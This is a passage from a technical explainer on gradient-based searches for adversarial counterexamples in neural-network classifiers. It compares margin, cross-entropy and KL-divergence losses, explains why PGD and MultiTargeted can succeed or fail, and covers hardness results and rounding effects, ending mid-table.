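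Exact maximisation of the cross-entropy can miss a counterexample only when the largest margin in the ball, M, is positive but no larger than log(C − 1), which is 0.69 for three classes, 2.2 for ten and 6.9 for a thousand. If M is above log(C − 1), the two-sided bound implies that the cross-entropy at the input with that margin is above log C. The maximum cross-entropy is at least as high, so the input that attains it must have a wrong label. In the two-input example M is 0.13. Multiplying all the logits by ten before computing the cross-entropy changes no label but raises M to 1.3, and the maximiser of the rescaled cross-entropy is then a counterexample. The objection therefore depends partly on the scale of the logits, which an attacker is free to change.

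Cross-entropy can still work in practice because, in the standard procedure that Gowal and colleagues describe, the surrogate loss only supplies the gradient. The program checks the label after every step, keeps any misclassified input, and may stop there. The search can therefore find a counterexample on its way to a correctly labelled maximum.

Gowal and colleagues report that cross-entropy and the margin loss tend to work equally well on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead in some cases. On one network tested by Robey and colleagues, an ordinary ten-step attack left 46.7% of the test images unbroken, while their margin-based attack, BETA, left 43.6%. On the same network at the end of training, the ordinary attack was slightly stronger, leaving 39.9% unbroken against BETA's 40.2%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), Robey's thesis, still describes the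 cross-entropy approach as suffering from a fundamental flaw. The proof establishes that a guarantee is missing, but how much this affects attack strength has to be measured, and on this network the difference was about three percentage points at most.

### How far the output has to move before the label changes

A divergence leaves the correct class out altogether and compares two outputs. Let p be the probabilities at the centre of the ball and q the probabilities at another input x′. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is

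KL(p‖q) = sum over i of pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

It is 0 when the two outputs are the same and positive otherwise. The order matters: KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) are usually different numbers.

The label can change only if the KL divergence reaches a certain minimum. Let p₁ and p₂ be the largest and second-largest probabilities at the centre. For the label to change, some other class j must have qⱼ ≥ q₁. We can derive the smallest KL that meets this condition in three steps.

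1. Hold the total s = q₁ + qⱼ fixed. KL falls as q₁ rises towards its old share of s, which is more than half. But q₁ can be at most half of s, so the cheapest choice is a tie, with q₁ = qⱼ = s/2.
2. Given a tie, KL is smallest when s equals p₁ + pⱼ and every other class keeps its old probability.
3. The remaining cost is p₁ log(2p₁/(p₁ + pⱼ)) + pⱼ log(2pⱼ/(p₁ + pⱼ)). It falls as pⱼ rises, so the runner-up is the cheapest class to promote.

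A label change therefore needs a KL of at least

p₁ log(2p₁/(p₁ + p₂)) + p₂ log(2p₂/(p₁ + p₂))

If an input's KL divergence from the centre is below a certain floor, the input certainly has the same label as the centre. The floor depends on how confident the network is at the centre. It is 0.46 when the top two probabilities there are 0.9 and 0.05, and 0.0002 when they are 0.51 and 0.49. It is never more than log 2.

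In the one-number example, the probabilities at the centre are 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, so the floor is 0.087. The table compares the losses.

| x | label | margin loss | cross-entropy | KL from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.863 | 0.248 |
| −0.84 | wrong | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.175 |
| −0.8 | right | −0.04 | 0.761 | 0.158 |
| 0 | right | −1 | 0.551 | 0 |
| 1 | right | −0.1 | 0.701 | 0.213 |

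The KL is higher at x = 1 than at x = −0.84, although only x = −0.84 is a counterexample. If the input also could not go below −0.84, as pixel values cannot go below 0, the largest KL on the remaining interval would be at x = 1. An exact search for that maximum would then return a correctly classified input and miss the counterexample at x = −0.84. Maximising cross-entropy would still find the counterexample here.

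Cross-entropy has an upper threshold, above which the label must have changed, but KL has none. If the original class stays on top while the probability of another class falls towards zero, that other class contributes its old probability times −log of its new one, which grows without limit. In the example, an output of 0.6, 0.4 and one ten-billionth has a KL of 4.4 from the centre, about fifty times the floor, and its label is still 0.

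KL can rank a change that keeps the label far above one that flips it, as with the blurry digit of Casadio and colleagues. If "7" and "9" share all the probability, lowering the predicted digit's probability from 51% to 49% flips the label and gives a KL of 0.0008. Raising it from 51% to 91% keeps the label and gives a KL of 0.54, more than 600 times as much.

With the arguments in the other order, the divergence is bounded, since KL(q‖p) cannot exceed −log of the smallest probability at the centre. In the example, the highest value compatible with an unchanged label is 0.551, reached when the output puts all its probability on class 0, so anything higher would prove a change. This doesn't help much in the example, where the value at x = −1 is only 0.250. Papers use both orders, so readers can't tell from the term "KL attack" alone which of the two results applies.

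The published relative of the floor concerns this second order. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, use the Rényi divergence, a family of measures with a parameter α:

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) · log(sum over i of pᵢ (qᵢ/pᵢ)^α)

Their first lemma says that if the most probable classes of P and Q differ, then for any α above 1

D_α(Q‖P) ≥ −log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2·(½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)))

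where p₁ and p₂ are again the two largest probabilities in P. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes KL, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) notes in restating the result. The bound then becomes −log(1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²). With the example's probabilities this is 0.093, close to the 0.087 for the other order.

Li and colleagues use the lemma to prove robustness. Their classifier adds Gaussian noise to the image, classifies many noisy copies, and returns the most frequent class. P is the share of copies assigned to each class, not the softmax output. If the image moves by an ℓ2 distance d, the Rényi divergence between the two distributions of noisy images is αd²/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Classifying the copies can't increase this divergence, so the most frequent class can't change while αd²/(2σ²) stays below the lemma's bound.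 A large divergence doesn't prove that the class has changed. If the shares were the example's 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, the best choice of α would prove the class constant out to a distance of about 0.43σ.

### Why a divergence search cannot start at the centre

A gradient search for a large KL never moves if it starts at the centre of the ball. KL is never negative and is 0 at the centre, so the centre is a minimum and the gradient there, if it exists, is zero. A search on cross-entropy doesn't have this problem. In the example, the slope of cross-entropy at x = 0 is −0.064, which sends the search left, towards the counterexamples, while the slope of KL is exactly 0.

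Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, use the second derivative. Close to the centre, for a small change r,

KL ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of KL at the centre. The r of length ε that makes this largest points along the dominant eigenvector of H, the direction in which KL curves upwards most steeply. Computing H and its eigenvectors would be far too slow for images, so they approximate the direction by power iteration, which multiplies a random unit vector d by H, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Provided d isn't perpendicular to the dominant eigenvector, it converges to it.

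The product Hd can also be approximated without computing H. Because the gradient of KL is zero at the centre, its gradient at the nearby point ξd, divided by ξ, is approximately Hd. Miyato and colleagues set ξ to one millionth, and each iteration takes one backpropagation, the standard computation of a network's gradient. They found that one iteration was enough. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, training with one, two and four iterations gave test errors of 14.18%, 14.19% and 14.25%. They warn that one iteration may not be enough for every dataset and model, because that depends on how much larger the largest eigenvalue is than the others.

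The approximation gives r and −r the same value, so it doesn't show which direction is worse. In the example, H is the single number 0.473, and the approximate KL is 0.236 at both ends of the interval, while the true values are 0.213 at x = 1 and 0.248 at x = −1. The sign of r depends on the random starting vector, so the method returns the counterexample half of the time and a correctly classified input the other half. Checking both r and −r would fix this here, but would take one more run of the network.

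Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, use a simpler remedy in their training method, TRADES. The training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy at the original input, plus a weight times the largest cross-entropy, over the ball, between the output p at the original input and the output q at the changed one. This second cross-entropy, −∑ pᵢ log qᵢ, differs from KL(p‖q) only by a number that doesn't depend on the changed input, so the same changed input maximises both.

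The loss is flat at the original image, so TRADES starts from that image plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. For CIFAR-10 it then takes ten steps. Each step changes every pixel by 0.007 in the direction of its gradient's sign, then projects the image back into the ball of radius 0.031. The gradient is tiny this close to the centre, but the step uses only its sign, so the first step is as long as any other.

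In the one-number example, KL rises steadily in both directions from the centre. The search climbs to x = 1 from a start at 0.001 and to x = −1 from a start at −0.001, so the result of TRADES' search also depends on the random sign of its starting point. Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a more exhaustive inner search would lead to a better defence.

The theory behind TRADES covers only two classes and uses a different inner loss. A two-class network can have a single score f(x) whose sign gives the label. The inner loss is φ(f(x)·f(x′)/λ), where λ is a positive constant and every φ listed in the paper is non-increasing. This loss can grow only when f(x′) moves towards the opposite sign, and it is at least 1 whenever the label flips. It works like a margin loss and generally has a useful slope at the centre. For more than two classes, TRADES replaces it with the cross-entropy between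 the two outputs, a step described in the paper as a heuristic. The cross-entropy also grows when the network becomes more certain of the label it already had, as with the blurry digit, so the theorem doesn't carry over to the search that TRADES runs in practice. Robey and colleagues make the related objection that the divergence term leaves the TRADES objective uncalibrated, meaning that a network that minimises it need not minimise the error.

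### When a divergence is the right thing to maximise

The divergence can be used to train on unlabelled inputs because computing it doesn't require the true class. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), an earlier version of the method, already defined the search as one for the direction in which the output is most sensitive in KL. The later paper trained networks to keep their output steady in that direction. With labels for only 100 MNIST digits, their test error was 1.36%, against 6.81% for networks trained to resist random changes. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it was 14.87% against 18.56%. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) also applies the TRADES term to unlabelled inputs, but with the output for the changed input as the first argument of KL.

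A missing label is a weaker reason to maximise a divergence when the goal is falsification. If the property requires that the network's own prediction not change, that prediction can replace the true label y in the margin loss. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library of attacks, states that the library's KL-maximising method is "not intended to create adversarial samples resulting in misclassification". The method is meant to supply training examples that make the network smoother.

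The stronger reason to use a divergence applies when the property itself limits how far the output may move. Dreossi and colleagues cover this case, because their definition of a falsifying input requires only that the loss between the old and new outputs reach some threshold β. If the property requires KL to stay at or below δ throughout the ball, the violation score is KL − δ. Because the property bounds the divergence directly, the maximum of this score over the ball is positive exactly when the property fails, by the same proof as for the margin loss.

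Regression is the clearest example, because the output is a number and there is no label to change. If the network's output μ is treated as the mean of a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ, the KL divergence between two outputs is (μ − μ′)²/(2σ²), which is proportional to the squared change in the output. For a network that predicts a steering angle, with σ set to 1 degree, requiring the KL divergence to be at most 12.5 is the same as requiring the angle to change by at most 5 degrees.

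In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The network is a policy, which takes an observation of the current state and returns a probability distribution over actions. Small errors in the observation can change the policy's actions and reduce its reward. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) bounds this drop in reward, and *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization* (2024) later uses the bound. The drop is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance between the policy's action distributions at a true state and at a changed observation of it. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. It is hard to compute for most distributions, but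 it is never more than √(KL/2), and KL has a simple formula for the Gaussian distributions that many policies use.

The maximal-action-difference attack from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) maximises this KL directly. Starting from the true observation s₀, it repeatedly computes the gradient of the KL, adds Gaussian noise, takes a signed step and clips the result to the allowed range. The gradient is zero at s₀, so noise alone determines the first step, which makes this a variant of the random start in TRADES. The paper reports that the attack usually does more damage than random changes or an attack guided by the critic, a second network that estimates future reward. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) reuses the attack and adds a rule that stops the search once neither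 the observation nor the critic's estimate is changing much.

If the requirement is about reward, though, the attacker is again maximising an upper bound, this time on the loss of reward. A small KL everywhere limits that loss, but a large KL doesn't prove that any reward is lost. For example, a driving policy may switch from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right, which gives a large KL but the same reward. To falsify a requirement about reward, one has to run the policy on the changed observations and measure its reward.

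## When gradient ascent provably finds a counterexample

A gradient search computes the loss and its slope only at the inputs it visits, so it can draw conclusions about the rest of the ball only if those slopes determine the loss there. They do if the loss is linear in the input, and most known guarantees cover networks that are linear, or nearly linear, inside the ball.

### One step on a linearised loss

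Let L be the loss to maximise, x₀ the centre of the ball, and g the gradient of L at x₀, which lists the slope of L in each coordinate. For a small change r,

L(x₀ + r) ≈ L(x₀) + g₁r₁ + … + gₙrₙ

The right-hand side is the linearised loss. In an ℓ∞ ball, each rᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε whatever the others are, so we can maximise each term separately. The term gᵢrᵢ is largest when rᵢ is ε with the same sign as gᵢ, and it then equals ε|gᵢ|. The input that maximises the linearised loss over the whole ball is therefore

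x₀ + ε · sign(g)

and the linearised loss rises there by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|), which is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient.

The fast gradient sign method returns this input. Gowal and colleagues credit the method to a 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. *Understanding Adversarial Training* (Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, 2015) derives the method by maximising the linearised loss.

Other balls have other best steps. In an ℓ2 ball, the best change points along the gradient itself, r = εg/|g|, and the gain is ε times the ℓ2 norm of g. In an ℓ1 ball, where the absolute changes may add up to at most ε, the best change spends the whole budget on the coordinate with the steepest slope. For a gradient of (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.1, the results are:

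| Ball | Best change | Gain in the linearised loss |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.45 |
| ℓ2 | (0.094, −0.031, 0.016) | 0.32 |
| ℓ1 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.30 |

The gap between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 gains widens with the number of coordinates. If the slope is 0.01 at each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, a radius of 0.1 gives a gain of 0.784 under ℓ∞ and 0.028 under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, changes too small to notice in any one pixel can therefore add up to a large change in the output.

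If pixels must stay between 0 and 1, clipping the signed ℓ∞ step to that range still gives the exact maximiser of the linearised loss, because the allowed set is still a box and each coordinate can be maximised separately. Clipping an ℓ2 step is only approximate, because it can leave unused budget that could go to other pixels.

The step maximises the linearised loss exactly, but the real loss may differ. In the one-number example, the slope of cross-entropy at x = 0 is −0.064, so the signed step of length 1 lands on x = −1, which is a counterexample. The real gain is 0.312, about five times the linearised gain of 0.064. For the loss aimed at class 2, the slope is −1.2 everywhere, so the loss rises from −1 to 0.2, exactly as predicted. The margin loss has no slope at x = 0, because the lines for classes 1 and 2 meet there. Whether the step lands on the counterexample or on x = 1 depends on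 how the software breaks the tie.

A ReLU network is linear wherever no neuron switches between zero and a positive value. If no neuron switches anywhere in the ball, one signed step for each wrong class gives the exact maximum of that class's targeted loss, and the largest of these maxima is M, the maximum of the margin loss. The one-step attack then finds a counterexample if one exists, and a negative M proves robustness. Katz and colleagues describe an earlier method that looks for adversarial examples only in neighbourhoods small enough to fix every ReLU. In larger balls some neurons usually switch, and the gradient at the centre can then be very different from the gradient near the edge.

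### Many steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking short steps and computing a new gradient after each one. Despite its name, it ascends the loss. Gowal and colleagues set it out as an algorithm, which for a label property runs as follows:

1. Choose a random input in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss there, and move each coordinate by a small amount α in the direction of its slope's sign.
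3. If the result lies outside the ball, project it back. For ℓ∞, clip each coordinate to within ε of the centre. For ℓ2, shrink the whole change to length ε.
4. Run the network on the new input. If the label is wrong, return the input and stop. Otherwise, keep it if it is the best so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, K.
6. Start again from a new random input until N runs are complete.

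Under ℓ∞, each pass through steps 2 and 3 is a small fast gradient sign attack. The inputs within α of the current one form a box, and the ball is also a box, so their overlap is a box too. The signed step followed by clipping exactly maximises the loss, linearised at the current input, over that overlap.

"Best" in step 4 means best under the loss the tester cares about, not the surrogate. Under the 0-1 loss, all correctly classified inputs tie, so no input is worth keeping until the first violation, which ends the search. Keeping the best input matters in adversarial training, where the goal is a high loss whether or not the label changes.

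A common step size is about ε/10, so ten steps can take the search from the centre to the edge and twenty can take it across the ball. Gowal and colleagues found that the popular recipe (signed steps of fixed size on cross-entropy) was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tried over a year. They usually start tuning from the margin loss and Adam, which adapts the step in each coordinate to past gradients. The initial step size is 0.1, and they divide it by ten halfway through the run and again at three quarters. As a rule of thumb, they tune these choices with a single run and then use the remaining compute for more runs. In their paper, "two restarts" means two runs in total.

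### Traces on the one-number example

Suppose the search starts at x = 0.1 and takes signed steps of 0.25. The margin loss and cross-entropy send it in opposite directions:

| Step | Margin ascent: x | Margin loss | Cross-entropy ascent: x | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | −0.910 | 0.10 | 0.547 |
| 1 | 0.35 | −0.685 | −0.15 | 0.566 |
| 2 | 0.60 | −0.460 | −0.40 | 0.616 |
| 3 | 0.85 | −0.235 | −0.65 | 0.697 |
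| 4 | 1.00 | −0.100 | −0.90 | 0.810 |

From the same start, margin ascent again follows class 1 to the edge of the ball and finds no counterexample. Cross-entropy ascent reaches a counterexample at its fourth step and stops. The slope of cross-entropy is 0.9p₁ − 1.2p₂. At x = 0.1, p₁ is 0.233 and p₂ is 0.189, so the slope is −0.017. It is negative because class 2's logit changes fast enough, compared with class 1's, to outweigh class 2's lower probability.

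The slope of cross-entropy is zero where 0.9p₁ = 1.2p₂. This happens at x = ln(4/3)/2.1, or about 0.137, and every start below that point leads to the counterexamples. For the margin loss the dividing point is 0. The loss aimed at class 2 always slopes the same way and has no dividing point. If the start is uniformly random on the interval from −1 to 1, the chances of finding a counterexample are:

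| Loss | Starts that succeed | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | below 0 | 50% | 75% |
| Cross-entropy | below 0.137 | 57% | 81% |
| Aimed at class 2 | all | 100% | 100% |

These figures hold when each search has enough steps. With steps of 0.25, the search aimed at class 2 may need eight to cross the interval. With only four, it would succeed from starting points below 1/6 and fail from the rest. Its success rate would then be 58%, hardly better than the rate with cross-entropy.

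Cross-entropy's small advantage over the margin loss depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by ten before computing the loss moves the dividing point to 0.014, and cross-entropy then succeeds about as often as the margin loss. Multiplying by 0.1 moves the dividing point to 1.37, outside the interval, so every start succeeds. At that scale the probabilities are almost equal, so the search follows whichever wrong class has the steeper slope. Here that class can overtake the correct one, but in another network the search could follow a class that can't.

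The one-number example closely follows a diagram in the paper by Gowal and colleagues, which gives the same 75% success rate for two runs on the margin loss. They also draw a case in which the winning class leads over only a small part of the interval, and two runs succeed 25% of the time. A single run therefore succeeds about 13% of the time, and 21 runs would be needed for a 95% chance of success.

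### A guarantee for linear networks

Gowal and colleagues propose MultiTargeted, an attack that uses PGD with a different targeted loss in each run. With C classes, targeting each wrong class once takes C − 1 runs.

By their theorem, C − 1 runs always find an optimal attack if the network is linear and the set of allowed inputs is convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members, as every ball does. Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee even for linear networks. The margin loss of a linear network is the largest of several linear functions, and cross-entropy is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions. Both losses are convex, meaning their graphs curve upwards like a bowl. Gradient ascent climbs the side of the bowl on which it starts, but another side may be higher. More random starts make it more likely, but not certain, that a run will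 start on the highest side.

A targeted loss on a linear network is linear, so gradient ascent on it can stop only at its true maximum over the allowed set. If the search stopped at an input a while another allowed input b had a higher loss, the loss would rise at a constant rate along the straight line from a to b. That line lies inside the allowed set, so the search could still increase the loss from a. The largest of the C − 1 maxima is M. Gowal and colleagues add that the same argument works when the logit differences are strictly monotonic. If that means monotonic in every coordinate, the best input in an ℓ∞ ball is a corner, and signed steps lead there.

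For a linear network and an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 ball, the theorem's procedure takes more computation than necessary, because one step per class from the centre gives each maximum exactly. The theorem is useful for convex sets of other shapes, where no simple formula gives the best step.

The theorem's statement is also broader than its proof supports. It covers attacks on either surrogate loss, but the optimal attack it guarantees maximises the margin loss and may not maximise cross-entropy. The two-input classifier of Robey and colleagues is linear and its ball is convex, but the input with the highest cross-entropy in that ball is classified correctly. Small-step ascent on cross-entropy ends at that input, (0, −0.2), from any start in the ball, so it can find a counterexample only before it gets there. One of MultiTargeted's two runs ends at (0.57, −0.43), which has lower cross-entropy but is the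 better result for falsification because it is misclassified.

Gowal and colleagues also measured how often ordinary PGD fails in the linear case. They generated a million single-input classifiers with weights and biases drawn at random between −1 and 1, treated the class predicted at x = 0 as correct, and set the radius to 1. With three classes and two runs, ordinary PGD succeeded in 96.16% of the cases in which a counterexample existed, while MultiTargeted must succeed in all of them. Ordinary PGD never failed when both wrong classes could win somewhere in the ball, but succeeded only 92.39% of the time when just one could. It follows that only one wrong class could win in about half of the attackable cases.

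A success rate of 92% is well above the 75% in the one-number example, so that example is an unfavourable case for ordinary PGD. The gap between the attacks grows as the network can be made to predict fewer wrong classes, a property that Gowal and colleagues call the hallmark of a good classifier. Random starts are therefore least reliable on the networks that are hardest to falsify.

When there are many classes, the attack can save compute by targeting only the few wrong classes with the highest logits at the centre, but this loses the guarantee. In the one-number example with a centre of 0.1 and a radius of 1, class 1 has the highest logit of the wrong classes at the centre but never has the highest logit overall, so attacking that class alone would miss the counterexamples near x = −0.9.

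### Why the guarantee does not reach deep networks

A second version of the theorem requires only that the network be linear inside the ball, not everywhere. Deep networks generally aren't, and two ReLU neurons are enough to break the guarantee. Take two classes with the logits

z₀ = 0 and z₁ = 0.9·ReLU(x) + 1.2·ReLU(−x) − 1

on the interval from −1 to 1. At every x, z₁ equals the margin loss of the three-class example. There is only one wrong class, so MultiTargeted needs a single run. From any start above 0 the run climbs to x = 1 and stops with a loss of −0.1, missing the counterexamples below −5/6. Splitting the search by class helps when the misleading peak belongs to a different class, but here both peaks belong to the same one.

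This network also shows that Gowal and colleagues make too broad a claim about deeper models when they write that the linear analysis still applies whenever the set of outputs the network produces on the ball is convex. The outputs here form a straight segment, which is convex, with z₀ at 0 and z₁ ranging from −1 to 0.2, but a single run still fails from half of the starts. The proof needs each logit difference to be linear in the input, as stated in the second theorem.

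The allowed set must also be convex. On a non-convex set, gradient ascent can get stuck even when the loss is linear, at a point where every direction that increases the loss leads out of the set. Gowal and colleagues illustrate two cases with a linear network and a non-convex set. In one, ordinary PGD is more likely than MultiTargeted to find the worst input. In the other, the set is shifted slightly and MultiTargeted is more likely to find it.

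They expect the attack to do well when a network is close to linear, so they tried to measure how close several trained networks are. For each network, they computed the gradients of the logits at 100 random inputs around a test image and collected them in a matrix. They count the network as nearly linear if one direction accounts for nearly all of the variation. By this measure, adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are nearly linear around test images, and a well-known MNIST network is less so. This fits their finding that MultiTargeted had the advantage on CIFAR-10 but not on that MNIST network.

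However, the measure only shows whether the gradients are parallel, and gradient ascent also requires them to point the same way. The two-neuron network above has a single input, so its gradients are all parallel and it would score as perfectly linear, even though the gradient changes sign in the middle of the ball.

### Limits on any fast search

Other algorithms can't close this gap in general. An algorithm is "fast" here if its running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would also yield a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, an assumption usually written P ≠ NP.

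Katz and colleagues argue that it is NP-complete (NP-hard, with solutions that are quick to check) to decide whether a ReLU network has an input that meets given linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. They translate 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three variables or negated variables, and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false, and computes a negation as 1 − x. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

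1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

which is 1 if at least one entry is 1 and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the clauses, so it equals the number of clauses exactly when an assignment satisfies them all.

Network inputs are real numbers, so a solver could choose values between 0 and 1. To prevent this, Katz and colleagues add the expression max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) for each variable x, with δ a very small number, and require it to lie between 0 and δ. But x = 0.5 gives 0, which passes. If every variable is 0.5, the entries of each clause add up to 1.5 and each clause gives 1, so the network would accept every formula, including those with no solution. Requiring the expression to equal δ would fix this, since only x = 0 and x = 1 then qualify.

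Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, point out that the NP-hardness proof by Katz and colleagues mishandles real values, and they give a corrected proof. They also fill a gap in the proof that the problem is in NP, which requires that a solution can be checked in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues propose checking the input itself, but don't show that its numbers are short enough to write down in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange instead specify which neurons are active, which reduces the problem to a linear program that can be solved in polynomial time. For networks with a fixed number of ReLU neurons, the problem can therefore be solved exactly in polynomial time by trying every pattern of active and inactive neurons. The general problem is still NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and one output, and also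 when the weights and biases take only one negative value, zero and one positive value.

Those proofs allow arbitrary linear conditions, so by themselves they don't show that local robustness is hard. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) come closer in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*. They prove that a basic verification task is hard for a network with one hidden layer and one output on any input set that contains an open set, such as any ball of positive radius. The difficulty therefore comes from the network, not the shape of the input set. The sign of the exact maximum of the margin loss over a ball would settle such tasks, so computing that maximum is at least as hard.

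Approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is also NP-hard, according to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo et al., 2025). If the maximum is either 0 or positive, such an approximation must return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it answers the yes-or-no question of whether the maximum is positive. The same paper studies networks with few inputs. A network with d inputs, ℓ − 1 hidden layers and at most n neurons in each splits the input space into at most about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions on which it is linear, and an algorithm can go through them one by one. Under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, no algorithm does essentially better in general. For an ACAS Xu network, with five inputs and six hidden layers averaging 50 neurons, the bound is 50³⁰, or about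 10⁵¹ regions.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) studies the distance r₀ from an input to its closest adversarial example. Suppose an algorithm guarantees that there is no adversarial example within distance r. The paper proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep r₀/r below about ln n for every network with n neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is 9.2, but the theorem is asymptotic, so it doesn't give an exact bound for any particular size. It covers only ℓ1 distance, so it doesn't directly apply to maximising a loss over an ℓ∞ ball.

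PGD with a modest number of steps and restarts is a fast randomised algorithm. If it had a good chance of finding a counterexample in every network that has one, every problem with quickly checkable solutions would have a fast randomised algorithm, which few computer scientists believe. So it must fail on some networks. But the hardness proofs concern only the worst case, and they use networks built to encode logical formulas. Networks with random weights behave very differently.

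### One step is enough on random networks

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, study networks of the form

f(x) = (1/√k) · (sum over l of a_l ψ(w_l · x))

with k neurons and d inputs. Each w_l is a random Gaussian vector of length about 1, each a_l is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The sign of f(x) is the label, so f plays the part of a logit difference between two classes. The input x has length √d. Their theorem says that, with high probability, one step along the gradient of f, or against it if f(x) is positive, changes the sign. The step's length is a constant that doesn't grow with d. For 784 inputs, x has length 28, so a step of length 1 would be under 4% of it.

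The proof uses three facts, each of which holds with high probability:

- The score f(x) is of constant size.
- The gradient at x has constant length.
- The gradient hardly changes within any distance that is small compared with √d.

Together they mean that f is almost linear over a region much larger than the step needed to change its sign. A short lemma shows that if the gradient varies by at most 10% of its length along the step, the actual change in f differs from the linearised change by at most 10%. The proof takes a step whose linearised change is at least ten times the score, so the label changes even with an error of that size.

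The near-linearity holds in every direction, so a signed step should also work. The entries of a random gradient are of similar size, so its ℓ1 norm is about 0.8√d times its ℓ2 norm. By the gain formula for the ℓ∞ ball, a radius of order 1/√d would be enough to change the sign, while the entries of x are typically of size 1.

In the ReLU version, the same proof also works with a direction that doesn't depend on the input, the sum of a_l w_l over the neurons. A single fixed change would therefore fool the network on most inputs, provided its sign matches the label.

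Bubeck and colleagues tested this on networks with one to six hidden layers, drawing 100 random networks for each setting and 100 random inputs for each network. They searched for the smallest step multiplier, up to 20, that changed the sign of the network's output. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 neurons, the step succeeded on all 10,000 inputs. Deeper networks also reached 100%, but only with larger input dimensions and widths. The theorem covers only one hidden layer, so the evidence here for deeper networks is experimental.

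For smooth activations, the theorem also requires the width to grow more slowly than an exponential in d. For ReLU, the width must in addition exceed d by a factor of about log² d. An earlier result by Daniely and Schacham covers ReLU networks much narrower than d, using several steps of gradient descent instead of one. Neither result covers a small range of widths around d. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the theorem to a broader range of activation functions. As the input dimension and the width grow, the length of the step relative to the input tends to zero, while the chance that the step changes the output's sign tends to one.

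All of these results assume that the weights are drawn at random, independently of the input. Training breaks this assumption because it adjusts the weights to the data. The theorem also sets the size of the change to the input, so if the property allows only smaller changes, the theorem doesn't establish whether a counterexample exists.

Bubeck and colleagues point out that training on one-step adversarial examples makes networks somewhat robust to one-step attacks but not to attacks with several steps. They say that explaining this is an open theoretical challenge. The effect is connected to gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead the search although counterexamples exist.

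## Controlled comparisons of loss functions on trained networks

Researchers compare losses by experiment because there is no general guarantee that a search will succeed on a deep network. They fix the network, the ball and the number of steps, change only the loss, and count the test images that each search fails to break. The loss with the lowest count gives the strongest attack. Cross-entropy and the margin loss are mathematically similar, but their results differ by tens of percentage points in some of these experiments, and much of the gap comes from rounding.

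### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the input is

(p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + sum over i ≠ y of pᵢ · ∇zᵢ

where ∇zᵢ lists the slopes of logit i. If the correct logit leads a wrong one by g, the wrong class has a weight of about exp(−g). Tiny weights would do no harm in exact arithmetic, since a signed step uses only the sign of the gradient. But networks usually run in 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, and rounding then removes parts of the formula in two stages:

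- Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, so adding less than half of that to 1 gives 1. Once the correct class leads its only rival by more than about 16.6, softmax returns exactly 1 for it, and the weight p_y − 1 becomes 0.
- The smallest positive 32-bit number is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. At a lead of about 104, exp(−g) rounds to 0 as well and the whole gradient vanishes.

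Multiplying all the logits of the one-number example by a constant shows both stages without changing any label. These are the values at x = 0:

| Multiplier | Lead of class 0 | p₀ in 32 bits | Slope of cross-entropy in 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
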